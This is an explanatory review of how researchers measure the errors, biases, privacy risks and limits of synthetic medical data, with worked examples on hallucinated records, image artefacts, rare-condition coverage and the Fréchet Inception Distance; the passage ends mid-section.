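# How the harms and limits of synthetic medical data are measured

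## What is synthetic medical data, and how is it judged?

Synthetic medical data are patient records, medical images and clinical texts that a computer model or set of rules produces to resemble real patient data. Researchers want them mainly because real data are hard to obtain. Privacy law restricts sharing, labelling takes up physicians' time, and a single hospital may see only a handful of cases of a rare disease.

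There is no generally agreed definition of synthetic medical data. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development* (Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues, 2025) uses one from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary, which covers artificially created data that represent "the structure, properties, and relationships seen in actual patient data" but contain no real information about individuals. Duke University (2025) quotes another wording from the FDA's glossary that also includes partially generated data. The difference matters because in a partially synthetic dataset, the generator (the model that produces the data) replaces only the sensitive columns, so each row still contains some of a real patient's values.

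The data come in three main forms. Tables hold a row for each patient, with columns for age, diagnoses or laboratory results, and sometimes a series of readings over time. Images include X-rays, CT and MRI scans and photographs of skin. Clinical text includes doctors' notes and discharge summaries. *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Across Multiple Medical Modalities* (Ibrahim, Al Khalil and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 249 papers and counted signals such as heart traces as a fourth type, though a trace is also a column of numbers in time order. The form affects how researchers can check the data. They can compare the averages of two tables directly, but a neural network must first turn images into numbers, and checking text still relies on human readers. Human evaluators did most of the judging for *LusoClin* (2026), a set of synthetic clinical notes in European Portuguese, and its developers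 found that evaluators tend to apply stricter standards of realism to synthetic notes.

### Where the data come from

Developers make most synthetic data by fitting a model to a hospital's real patient records and then drawing new records from the model. Rajotte, Bergen and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic data as an enabler for machine learning applications in medicine*, define synthetic data generation as this process. Their definition is narrower than the FDA's because it excludes data that a program simulates from rules.

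Synthea, an open-source patient simulator, is a leading example of the rule-based approach. It creates residents from census figures and runs each one through modules for particular diseases. In the ear infection module, a child has some chance, depending on age, of falling ill and visiting a clinic, and then some chance of receiving an antibiotic or a painkiller. The program uses no patient records, so it cannot leak any, but its output can be no better than its rules. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) examined about 1.2 million simulated residents of Massachusetts. Age and sex matched the real population well, but no simulated resident had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real patients in the state. Of 409 simulated admissions for a flare-up of chronic obstructive lung disease, 0.7% ended in death within 30 days,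 compared with 7% in reality, although a looser count of eligible admissions raised the simulated figure to 5.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to Synthea's reliance on clinical guidelines, which describe how care should go.

A language model can also write a clinical note from general knowledge. If a developer asks for the discharge summary of an elderly man with pneumonia, the model composes one from patterns in the books, articles and web pages it was trained on, and the note does not describe a particular patient. This approach can overlap with training on patient data, however. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, describe developers who first train a general language model further on real case notes, which raises the question of patients' privacy again. Methods for generating tables can also be mixed, and *Validating methods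 for inferring co-occurring diseases* distinguishes knowledge-driven, data-driven and hybrid generation.

### How the main generators work

Sequential decision trees generate a synthetic patient record one variable at a time. In *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data*, El Emam, Mosquera and Bass (2020) put the variables in a fixed order and draw the first, such as age, from its real distribution. They then fit a tree that predicts the next variable, such as diabetes, from age, run the synthetic age down the tree and draw a value from the branch where it ends. Each later variable gets a tree that uses all the earlier ones.

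A Bayesian network is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The program samples each variable in turn, given the values of the variables that point to it.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One, the generator, turns random numbers into records or images, and the other classifies each item as real or synthetic. Both improve until the synthetic items are hard to tell from the real ones. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output and leaves out rare patients.

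A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each real record into a short code and learns to rebuild the record from it. It generates new records by decoding randomly drawn codes, and these records are often too smooth.

Diffusion models add random noise to real data in small steps until only noise remains. A network learns to undo these steps and can then start from pure noise and produce a new image. Generation is slow because it takes many steps.

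Language models predict the next word from the words before it and write a text by repeating that prediction.

*Augmenting small tabular health data for training prognostic ensemble machine learning models* (Liu, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators (sequential trees, a Bayesian network, a GAN and a VAE) on 13 large health datasets, and none consistently beat the others.

### What people use synthetic data for

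The most common argument for synthetic data is that hospitals could share them without exposing patients. Rajotte and colleagues cite four efforts to obtain patient-level data from researchers who had published studies, with success rates of 58%, 46%, 14% and 0%. Synthetic copies might be easier to share. In *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, Baschet, Marque and colleagues (2026) report one case in which synthetic data cut the time needed to set up a cardiovascular data platform from 18 months to one, but they add that systematic evidence of such gains is scarce.

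A second use is enlarging small datasets, either overall or by adding cases of a rare disease or from an under-represented group. Generators can also fill in missing data, for example when a patient leaves a study early.

Software developers need realistic records to test whether a system works, and the standard for this use is lower. *Innovative digital twin framework for early risk detection and personalized perinatal healthcare* used women simulated with Synthea, with a target of 500, to check that a pregnancy-monitoring system could process its data streams. The system's developers stated that the simulated women were not evidence of clinical validity.

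The most ambitious use of synthetic medical data is in clinical trials. Duke University notes that a generator might supply the comparison group where giving patients a placebo would be unethical. *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models* describes a more modest use, in which synthetic patients stand in for those a cancer trial failed to recruit. The term "synthetic control arm" can mislead, because Pasculli and colleagues found that many authors use it for real patients from registries or earlier trials.

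Baschet and colleagues argue that people conflate two uses of synthetic data. Data that replaces real data should closely match the original distribution, but data that simulates something unobserved, such as a new treatment or population, may have to depart from it. Accuracy in one use is therefore weak evidence of fitness for the other.

### Fidelity, utility and privacy

Synthetic data are judged mainly on three properties, and *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) gives typical definitions of them. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data statistically resemble the real data. Utility is how well they serve a practical task, such as training a diagnostic model. Privacy concerns how much they reveal about the original data.

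For a table, a fidelity check might compare the spread of blood pressures in the real and synthetic data, or the correlation between blood pressure and age. For images, the usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses features from a neural network to measure the distance between sets of real and generated images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. Utility depends on the task, so one dataset can be useful for predicting death in hospital but of little use for studying a drug's side effects. Privacy tests often simulate an attack in which an analyst tries to work out whether a known person's record was in the training data.

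These properties can conflict, because a generator that copies its source more closely is also more likely to reproduce an actual patient. Rajotte and colleagues give outliers as the clearest case, because the unusual values that make a rare patient worth studying also make that patient identifiable. Researchers also do not give the three equal attention. *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* (Miletic and Sariyar, 2025) reviewed 115 studies and found that they often reported descriptive statistics and predictive performance but rarely assessed clinical realism, and that only 30% reported any privacy measure.

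### Why fidelity is not clinical validity

Synthetic medical data are clinically valid if they are true to real diseases and bodies. Statistical resemblance does not guarantee this, because a dataset can match every average in its source and still describe patients who could not exist. Tian and colleagues distinguish six layers between synthetic data and value to patients.

1. Statistical fidelity: the synthetic distributions resemble the real ones. Average kidney function is the same in both tables.
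2. Biological plausibility: the values respect the known limits of the body. No living patient has a kidney filtration rate below zero.
3. Clinical validity: the records follow the real course of disease. A patient with advanced chronic kidney disease does not recover normal function year by year without treatment, even if each yearly value is possible.
4. Downstream utility: a model trained on the data performs well on a real task, such as predicting kidney failure.
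5. External validity: the result holds at other hospitals, with other equipment and other populations.
6. Clinical decision utility: the data or the resulting model improve clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes.

Tian and colleagues stress that the literature uses "fidelity" to mean only statistical fidelity, so a claim that synthetic data "approach real data" needs separate evidence for everything below statistical fidelity on the list. The scheme comes from a narrative review and is a way of sorting claims. Its order is not based on an experiment.

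*Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) tested four generators by training them on a simulated cohort of 50,000 adults at risk of heart disease. The cohort stood in for real data, and because it was built from a hand-drawn causal graph, the true relations between variables were known. Two of the generators were GAN-based, one was a diffusion model and one was trained to fill in masked values. All four reproduced the overall distribution of each variable, but none preserved subgroups, the size of risk effects and the links between variables all at once.

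Synthetic data can score well overall but poorly in every subgroup examined. Kuo and colleagues found this when they trained risk models on the synthetic patients and checked calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Among people with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about 10% should go on to have a heart attack or similar event. An error score of 0 means perfect agreement. Over the whole cohort, the model trained on the best GAN's data scored 0.048, slightly better than the 0.065 of a model trained on the original data. Within the five bands of neighbourhood disadvantage, its error rose to between 0.15 and 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the original data. The result comes from a single dataset, itself simulated, so it doesn't show how often this happens in hospital records.

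### Training on synthetic patients, testing on real ones

The standard test of utility is "train on synthetic, test on real". *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (Esteban, Hyland and Rätsch, 2017) proposed it under that name. The researcher splits the real patients into two groups and trains the generator on only the first. The generator produces labelled synthetic patients, and the researcher trains a diagnostic model on these alone, then scores it on the second group of real patients. For comparison, the researcher trains another model directly on the first group and scores it on the second.

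Two scores are common in such tests. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model identifies as having it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In an invented example with ten patients, a model gives the four sick ones risk scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six healthy ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in 21 of the 24 (4 × 6) possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 21/24, or about 0.88. If the clinic raises an alarm at 0.5 or above, it catches three of the four sick patients, a sensitivity of 75%. If a second model, trained on synthetic data, gives every patient half those scores, the ranking and the AUROC stay the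 same, but no score reaches 0.5 and the sensitivity is zero. The two models would look equally good in a study that reported only AUROC.

Hyland and colleagues applied their test to 17,693 intensive-care patients. Models used four hours of bedside readings to predict whether a vital sign would cross a danger threshold in the next hour. For low blood oxygen, the AUROC was 0.96 after training on real patients and 0.88 after training on synthetic ones. Across all seven thresholds, it ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 with real training data and from 0.84 to 0.96 with synthetic data. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, training on real data and testing on synthetic, but thought it less informative because a generator that produced only one convincing type of patient would pass.

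The performance gap between models trained on synthetic and real data can be much smaller. In a prediction task in *Spot the difference*, the synthetic-trained model had an AUROC of 0.892 on real patients, against 0.887 for the real-trained model. But its sensitivity was lower, at 65.4% against 67.7%, which means about 23 more missed cases per thousand sick patients. Differences this small may be due to chance.

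A separate design adds synthetic patients to real ones instead of replacing them. Liu and colleagues did this with seven small datasets, and the AUROC rose in all of them. The smallest gain was from 0.71 to 0.75, and the largest was from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.73. In their larger simulation, only datasets with certain features benefited, including a low initial AUROC.

Synthetic data can remain useful for a downstream task even when its records become less plausible, which is a reason to measure utility and plausibility separately. When Hyland and colleagues added noise during training to protect privacy, their GAN produced less realistic sequences with more extreme values. The AUROC for predicting low oxygen fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, although it fell further for some other thresholds. They suggest that the flaws mattered little because the task was to predict extreme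 values.

### The kinds of harm

Synthetic data can go wrong in six main ways, and each calls for its own kind of measurement.

- Fabricated content is material that corresponds to nothing in medicine. Evaluators of *LusoClin* found nonsensical passages and medical errors in a subset of the notes, and Tian and colleagues warn of images that contain anatomical structures that do not exist.
- Omitted content is a finding, disease or type of patient that the real data contain and the synthetic data lack. It is harder to notice, since every record that remains may look correct.
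- Distorted relations are false or missing links between variables. In the experiment by Kuo and colleagues, most of the synthetic datasets suggested connections that the original cohort did not have.
- Bias is a systematic disadvantage to some group of patients. A generator inherits the bias of its source and may magnify it, so researchers compare results group by group.
- Leakage occurs when synthetic data reveal something about the real people in the training set.
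- Contamination occurs when synthetic records pass into the training data of later models. Repeated over generations, this can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of variety and accuracy.

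## Which clinical errors does synthetic data contain, and how are they counted?

Fabricated and omitted content look different in a table of patients, a scan and a doctor's note, so researchers count them in different ways.

| Failure | Example | Usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible record | A woman with prostate cancer | Share of records that break a medical rule |
| Plausible record that matches no one | A man with an ordinary mix of illnesses that no real patient in the data has | Share of records with no exact match in the real population |
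| Invented or missing structure in an image | A lesion the patient does not have | Comparison with a reference scan, expert readers, or a diagnostic program run on the image |
| Broken time order | Treatment dated before the diagnosis | Share of patients with events out of sequence |
| Invented fact in a note | An allergy that appears nowhere in the patient's details | Comparison of the note with the facts the generator received |
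| Lost rare condition | No case of a rare cancer | Share of real categories that appear at least once in the synthetic data |

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several of these failures, so hallucination rates from two studies may measure unrelated things.

### Impossible records

Researchers count impossible records by writing medical rules and running a program that checks every record against them. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2022) used this method to compare five GANs trained on records from two American medical centres. Every GAN produced some patients whose sex did not fit a diagnosis, such as men with a high-risk pregnancy. One of them, DPGAN, adds noise during training to protect privacy. More than half of its patients with prostate cancer were female. About 55% of the real patients overall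 were female, so DPGAN seems to have learned almost no link between sex and the disease.

Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, trained seven generators on a million cases from the German cancer registries and checked whether the synthetic records followed three rules. Each case's full diagnosis code must agree with its shorter parent code (C50.4 is one part of the breast, C50 is breast cancer in general). Cancers of the genital organs must fit the patient's sex. The patient's age must fall within the range the real data show for that cancer. At most 0.06% of records broke the age rule. The table gives the results for the other two rules, along with coverage, which here means the share of real pairs of values (such as a given cancer in a given age group) that appear at least once in the synthetic data.

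| Generator | Codes disagree | Sex does not fit | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GReaT (language model) | 0% | 0% | 73.4% |
| PrivSyn (statistical method) | 0.08% | under 0.01% | 94.0% |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 1.07% | 0.02% | 93.7% |
| TVAE (autoencoder) | 21.13% | 0.19% | 92.3% |
| TableDiffusion (diffusion) | 24.93% | 0.02% | 45.5% |
| CTGAN (GAN) | 46.41% | 0.57% | 98.1% |
| PGM (graph model) | 93.48% | 7.97% | 96.7% |

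The error rate depends heavily on which rules are counted. Disagreeing codes are mostly a bookkeeping fault, because an analyst could delete the shorter code and derive it again from the full one. A cancer in an organ the patient does not have is a medical error, and about 80,000 of PGM's million records contain one. The share of records that violate a rule, 93%, is therefore very little guide to how dangerous the data are.

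Studies can count faulty records or distinct faults, and the two counts can rank models differently. TableDiffusion produced only 598 different wrong pairs of codes but repeated them across a quarter of its records, while TabDDPM produced 4,889 different wrong pairs, spread over about 1% of its records.

Escudié and colleagues generated only 10,000 records with GReaT, compared with a million from the others, because it took so much computation to run. Those 10,000 records contained no errors, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

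Choosing the rules is a harder problem. Yan and colleagues derived theirs from the real data, and the age rule in the registry study works the same way. If a hospital's records contain no man with breast cancer, a rule learned from them would reject such a patient, even though men can have the disease. Rules written by clinicians avoid this but take a lot of expert time. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that needs less expert time. Language models propose equations and logical conditions, a program tests them against the whole real table, and another program repairs synthetic rows that break them. A rule that passes this test may still not hold for patients outside that table.

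When researchers run several checks in a row, the order affects how many errors each one counts. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026) ran three checks on 512 cancer records written by language models. The format check rejected 148 records, the medical vocabulary check rejected another 24, and the cancer staging logic check rejected none. Yet one model, ClinicalCamel-70B, followed the staging logic in only about 40% of its records. Its other records also had formatting faults, so the format check had already removed them.

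Real data also violate plausibility rules. *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) reports 20 to 43 discrepancies per group of patients in real hospital data that had passed standard checks. Some came from formatting errors, and others arose because intensive-care patients differ from the general population whose disease rates served as the benchmark. A violation rate for synthetic data is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the real data it was generated from.

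### Plausible records that match no one

A synthetic record can follow every rule and still describe a patient who does not exist. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (El Emam et al., 2025) presents the largest count of such records. It defines a hallucination as a synthetic record that does not occur in the real population from which the training data came. The standard is the population rather than the training data because a good generator should produce patients who are not in the training data.

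This definition requires a whole population for comparison, so the researchers treated each of 12 large health datasets as a complete population. The datasets ranged from 30,662 intensive-care patients to about four million people discharged from Californian hospitals. The researchers made 6,354 variants, each of which kept all the patients but only a core set of columns needed to predict an outcome and a random selection of the others.

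They drew 10,000 patients from each variant and trained seven generators on each sample: sequential trees, a Bayesian network, a GAN, two VAEs, a method built on random forests, and a normalising flow (a neural network that turns random noise into data through reversible steps). The resulting 44,478 trained generators each produced ten synthetic datasets of 10,000 records.

The researchers grouped numerical values into bins and then looked for a real patient with the same value in every column. If there was none, they counted the record as a hallucination. Even a mismatch in one column out of 40 would be enough, whether that column held the patient's sex or an administrative code.

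The hallucination rate ranged from 0.3% to 100%, with a median of 99.1%, so only about 90 of the 10,000 records in a typical synthetic dataset matched a real person. The rate rose with the complexity of the data for all seven generators. The researchers calculated complexity from the number of values each column can take, added up over the columns.

Arithmetic explains most of this. Ten yes/no columns allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a population of one million can easily fill them all. Thirty allow 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and one million people can fill less than 0.1% of those. If a generator picked combinations at random, more than 999 out of 1,000 records would match no one. Actual generators do better because they favour common combinations. But real health data contain columns with far more than two values, and a single column with 1,000 possible diagnoses multiplies the number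 of combinations about as much as ten yes/no columns.

A rate of 99.1% is therefore weak evidence of clinical harm, because the measure gives equal weight to a woman with prostate cancer and a man with a slightly unusual set of prescriptions. A real patient who arrived at the hospital the day after the data were collected would often match no one either. A generator that copied its training patients would score a perfect 0% but leak their records. When Escudié and colleagues looked for unobserved combinations in only two columns at a time, the average rate was 1.6% for CTGAN and 0.01% for PrivSyn.

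El Emam's team considered counting only impossible records. They decided against it because each dataset would need its own expert-written rules, and because impossible records are a subset of those that match no one. A clinician would want to know the size of that subset, but the study does not give it.

The researchers also tested whether hallucinations make prediction models worse. They trained tree-based models and small neural networks on the synthetic records, then measured AUROC on 10,000 real patients not used in training. Most hallucination rates were close to 100%, so they kept only the populations where the rate varied enough to study, which left 8,766 of the 44,478 generators (19.7%).

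Hallucinations had no significant effect on AUROC for most generators. The largest significant loss was 0.0002 in AUROC for each percentage point of hallucination, for the GAN paired with the tree model. The study's abstract omits "for each percentage point", which makes the effect look a hundred times smaller than it is. At that rate, going from no hallucinations to 100% would lower AUROC by about 0.02, which is still small.

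The synthetic data were still not as good as the real data. For the Californian patients, the tree model had a median AUROC of 0.810 after training on real records and 0.666 after training on synthetic ones, but the hallucination rate did not explain the gap. The researchers suggest that many hallucinated records are wrong only in columns unrelated to the outcome, and that errors in rare categories barely affect an average score. They warn that hallucinations could matter more in other uses, such as a trial that matches treated patients to synthetic controls.

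The study has two further limitations. A hospital that receives a synthetic dataset usually has no access to the full population, so it cannot calculate the hallucination rate. The paper also discloses that El Emam held shares in Aetion at the time. Aetion supplied the software for the sequential trees, the generator with the lowest hallucination rate.

### Invented and missing structures in images

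Researchers were concerned about hallucinated findings in medical images before current generators existed. In 2018, Cohen, Luck and Honari showed that a network translating one type of brain MRI into another could add or remove tumours, depending on how common tumours were in its training images.

*DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to define and find such errors in nuclear medicine, where a scanner maps the spread of a radioactive tracer through the body. AI programs in this field clean up noisy low-dose scans or produce one type of scan from another. *DREAM* is a position statement, so it offers recommendations rather than measured error rates.

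The report defines hallucinations narrowly, as realistic-looking abnormalities or artefacts that are false when compared with a reference scan. It classes the erasure of a real lesion as a general error, but other researchers include erasures as hallucinations, so any count depends on the definition used. The two kinds of error can also be hard to separate in practice. In one of the report's examples, a PET scan generated from an MRI shows too much sugar uptake in a region towards the back and side of the brain. Low uptake there is a typical sign of Alzheimer's disease, so an invented signal could hide a real illness.

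Where a reference scan of the same patient exists, researchers can compare it directly with the AI's image. To calculate one measure, the hallucination index, they add noise to the reference until it is as grainy as the AI's image, then compute the distance between the two images' distributions of brightness. The index is sensitive to small numbers of very bright points, which is how a false tumour would often appear. Xia and colleagues list three weaknesses: nobody knows what value is unacceptable, the added noise does not behave like real PET noise, and a false spot in the liver counts the same as one in the bowel, where it would matter less.

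Another option is to run a diagnostic program, such as one that outlines tumours or classifies disease, on both the generated scan and the real one. Any difference between the results has some clinical meaning. However, this mixes the generator's errors with the diagnostic program's, and it misses invented structures that do not affect the chosen task.

Expert readers can mark false regions with boxes, describe them and rate their severity, but their agreement can be poor. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, asked two experts to mark hallucinated regions in 50 images. The experts' agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, was 0.30, well below the 0.60 that the researchers treat as acceptable. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two people marking at random would agree on half of the regions, a kappa of 0.30 means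 agreement on 65%.

Testing a hallucination detector requires images whose errors are already reliably labelled, so Kim and colleagues added the errors themselves. They degraded sharp brain MRI scans to imitate a cheap low-field scanner and had a diffusion model restore them. Their method then pushed the restoration away from the true image in one to three small patches and left the rest alone, so they knew exactly where each error was. The dataset has 4,350 images, with one ordinary restoration and two altered versions of each of 1,450 scan slices.

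One altered version contains intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the degraded scan that the program started from. The other contains extrinsic hallucinations, which are consistent with that scan but differ from the patient's real anatomy, so comparing the restored image with the scan cannot reveal them. Kim and colleagues trained a detector on these images, giving it only the restored image and the degraded scan. Its AUROC was 0.91 for intrinsic errors and 0.77 for extrinsic ones.

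The detector's AUROC was 0.73 on 300 outputs from ordinary restoration programs. This figure is the most relevant to practice but also the least certain, because people labelled those images by hand. They only had to say whether an image contained a hallucination, which is easier than marking regions, but their labels may still be unreliable.

The planted errors were hard to detect. Two experts trying to tell altered images from ordinary restorations were right 50.5% of the time, and the FID barely changed. The ordinary restorations were also AI output, so this test does not show that experts would confuse the altered images with real scans.

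These methods are easiest to apply to restoration and translation, where a real scan of the same patient can exist. A chest X-ray generated from a written request does not depict a real patient, so there is no reference scan to compare it with. A reader can only check whether it is anatomically possible and matches the request. Das, Sakib and Ahmed (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models*, asked general chatbots for a chest X-ray showing toe fractures, which is impossible. GPT-4o drew finger bones on a chest X-ray, while Gemini 2.5 Flash returned separate images of a chest and a foot and explained the problem. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

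Das and colleagues also object that both chatbots drew fluid around the right lung when the request did not name a side. A real patient could have fluid there, so showing an error would take many images of the same condition, nearly all with fluid on the right.

### Broken time order

The events in a patient history can each be plausible but appear in an impossible order. *Patient-Zero* (2025) gives typical rules for the order: symptoms begin before diagnosis, diagnosis comes before disease-specific treatment, and a response cannot come before treatment starts.

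Simpler tests check only the dates. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a set of notes produced by NHS England. A patient passes if no event is earlier than the previous one, and the score is the share of patients who pass. Chemotherapy on Monday followed by the first biopsy on Tuesday would pass, because the test ignores what the events are.

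*EHR2Path* (2025) counts implausible values and jumps in the vital signs and laboratory results produced by a model that generates the next stretch of a patient's hospital record. It flags any value outside the range that contains the middle 98% of real values, and any jump between consecutive readings that is larger than 99% of real jumps. The rates for generated records were generally low and similar to those for real ones. A generator should match the real rates because about 2% of real values fall outside the range by definition, so one that produced no such values would be leaving out the most extreme patients, who are often the sickest.

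Histories also differ in length, which makes it hard to match the events in one to those in another. Achterberg, Haas and Spruit (2024), in *On the evaluation of synthetic longitudinal electronic health records*, use dynamic time warping, an algorithm that stretches or compresses two sequences until they line up as well as possible. This gives an overall distance between two histories but does not show which event is out of place.

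### Invented facts and average patients in clinical notes

Checking a synthetic note for invented facts is easier if the developer sets the facts before the note is written. Poulett and colleagues took this approach for 70 patients with 20 to 50 notes each. GPT-4o wrote a timeline of each hospital stay and then one note per event. A second prompt asked a language model to compare each note with the patient's details and timeline and correct it where necessary. Other prompts asked it to rate each note from 1 to 5 for groundedness (whether the content follows from the given facts) and relevance (whether anything important is missing).

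A language model also wrote the timeline, so a note that faithfully repeats a medical error from it gets a perfect score. Another prompt checked whether the timelines were realistic, but a language model did that check too. Clinicians who read the notes found problems the pipeline had not removed, including sepsis with no identified cause and no record that staff had ruled out warning symptoms.

The clearest example of an "average" patient comes from the same project, in which GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. Such an allergy is plausible in any single note, so the error shows up only in a count across patients. The developers fixed it by drawing each patient's allergies at random according to national rates and passing the result to the model. They acknowledge that their notes may still reflect average cases more than unusual ones. The same kind of count would work for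 diagnoses, ages or complications, if someone thinks to make it and has real rates for comparison.

Poulett and colleagues do not report how many errors their automatic checkers caught. They suggest measuring a checker's agreement with human judgments, but do not report doing so. They also note that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, and the first of two answers. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, point out that a checker with the same blind spots as the generator may approve the generator's errors.

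Some checks don't use language models. In a set of 518 synthetic Hebrew discharge summaries, Apartsin and Aperstein confirmed that each of 1,222 labelled phrases, such as a decision to stop a drug, appeared word for word in its summary. This check is completely reliable for those phrases but doesn't cover the rest of the text.

Researchers can plant omissions, much as Kim and colleagues planted errors in brain scans. In one of their case studies, Apartsin and Aperstein trained models to check whether synthetic handover notes between nurses or clinicians were complete. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 would mean it found every case with no false alarms. Almost all of their 13 case studies used only synthetic text for testing, so the models could perform quite differently on real handovers.

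Human readers are not a reliable standard either, at least when they judge by general impression. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), physicians trying to tell real patient charts from synthetic ones correctly identified 52% of the real charts and 54% of the synthetic ones. The test used only five charts of each kind, so physicians may still have a modest ability to tell them apart. The result suggests that readers will not notice an invented fact in a well-written chart.

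Using explicit rules, two clinical reviewers in *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) agreed on 22 of 24 cases (kappa 0.875) when deciding whether synthetic charts supported a given conclusion, contradicted it or did not contain enough information. The contrast with the 0.30 in *HalluGen* suggests that agreement depends heavily on how precisely the question is defined, although the *PatientFlowSynth* cases were few and specially selected, and the task was quite different from marking regions of a brain scan.

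### Lost rare conditions

Inspecting individual records cannot reveal that a synthetic dataset is missing a whole disease. The simplest measure of such omissions is coverage, the share of categories in the real data that also appear in the synthetic data. Escudié and colleagues calculate it for single columns and for pairs of columns. The model TableDiffusion reproduced on average only 69.5% of the categories in a column.

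A generator that covers more pairs can also break more rules. CTGAN covered 98.1% of pairs, the most of any generator, but almost half of its records had inconsistent codes. GReaT broke no rules but covered only 73.4% of pairs, partly because its sample was small. A combination found in one patient in 100,000 will usually be absent from 10,000 records, however good the generator is.

*DISCO-TAB* (2026) reflects a common view in listing CTGAN among the generators that often suffer mode collapse and under-represent rare but clinically important patients. CTGAN's coverage result is compatible with this, because coverage measures only whether a category appears at all. If 5,000 real patients have a disease and only one synthetic patient does, the disease counts as covered. A researcher studying the disease needs to know how many synthetic cases there are, and preferably whether they have the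 right ages, symptoms and outcomes.

Developers may also remove rare conditions before training a generator. Achterberg and colleagues worked with 18,245 patients with heart disease caused by poor blood supply. They left out diagnoses related to pregnancy, birth defects and the period around birth, because these were extremely rare in the group, and they grouped more than 13,000 possible diagnosis codes into broad chapters. These choices were reasonable for a demonstration of evaluation methods, but if researchers compare the synthetic data with the simplified table, coverage can reach 100% even though the original conditions are missing from both.

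Removing impossible records after generation can have a similar effect. Escudié and colleagues warn that if errors are more common in some kinds of patient, deleting the faulty records leaves those patients under-represented. Suppose a generator makes 100 patients with a rare cancer and gives 40 of them the wrong sex, but makes this mistake in only 1% of patients with common cancers. Filtering brings the violation rate to zero but removes 40% of the rare cases. Training later models on the filtered data could make patients with the rare cancer even more under-represented.

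## Do the usual similarity scores detect these errors?

Checking for errors one record or image at a time takes medical rules, reference scans or expert readers. Similarity scores are easier to obtain because a program can calculate them for any two datasets. The best-known score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), and several scores for tables measure distances between columns. These scores detect large faults that affect a whole dataset, but they often miss small or rare ones, and some improve when the data get worse.

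### How the Fréchet Inception Distance works

The calculation uses InceptionV3, a neural network that learned to classify everyday photographs of objects, animals and scenes. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, its features. A program averages the features of the real images to get a list of means, μ₁, and does the same for the generated images to get μ₂. It also calculates a covariance matrix for each set, Σ₁ and Σ₂, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. The score is

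FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two lists of means. The second term compares the spread of the features, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same means and covariances score 0. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation.

An invented example with one feature shows how little the score can change when a generator omits a rare finding. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in images of healthy patients. In 1% of the real images there is a small tumour, which shifts the feature by 3. The real images then have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 1.044. The generator omits every tumour, so its images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score adds the squared differences between the means and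 between the standard deviations, which gives 0.03² + 0.044², or about 0.003. If every real image had a tumour, the score would be 3² = 9, so 100 times as many tumours would raise the score about 3,000 times.

A harmless difference can easily raise the score more than the missing tumours do. If the generator kept all the tumours but made every image slightly brighter, and this moved the feature by 0.06, the score would be 0.0036. Omitting a finding that changes many features at once would raise the FID more than this example suggests.

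The FID formula gives the exact distance between the two sets only if their features follow a suitable distribution, usually assumed to be normal (bell-shaped). Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, point out that the formula also holds for a wider family of distributions, so showing that features are not normal does not by itself discredit the FID. But a large healthy group with a small cluster of sick patients falls outside even this wider family. Because the FID uses only means and covariances, it can be 0 for two sets that differ in other ways.

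The FID also depends on the number of images. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) compared the same generator with the same collection of real brain scans at several sample sizes. The average FID was 169.5 with 25 images and 67.3 with 500. FIDs from papers with different sample sizes are therefore not comparable.

### Tests on deliberately altered brain scans

The FID does respond to faults that affect whole images. It rose at every step when Nishankar and colleagues added increasing noise or blur to 500 real brain scans.

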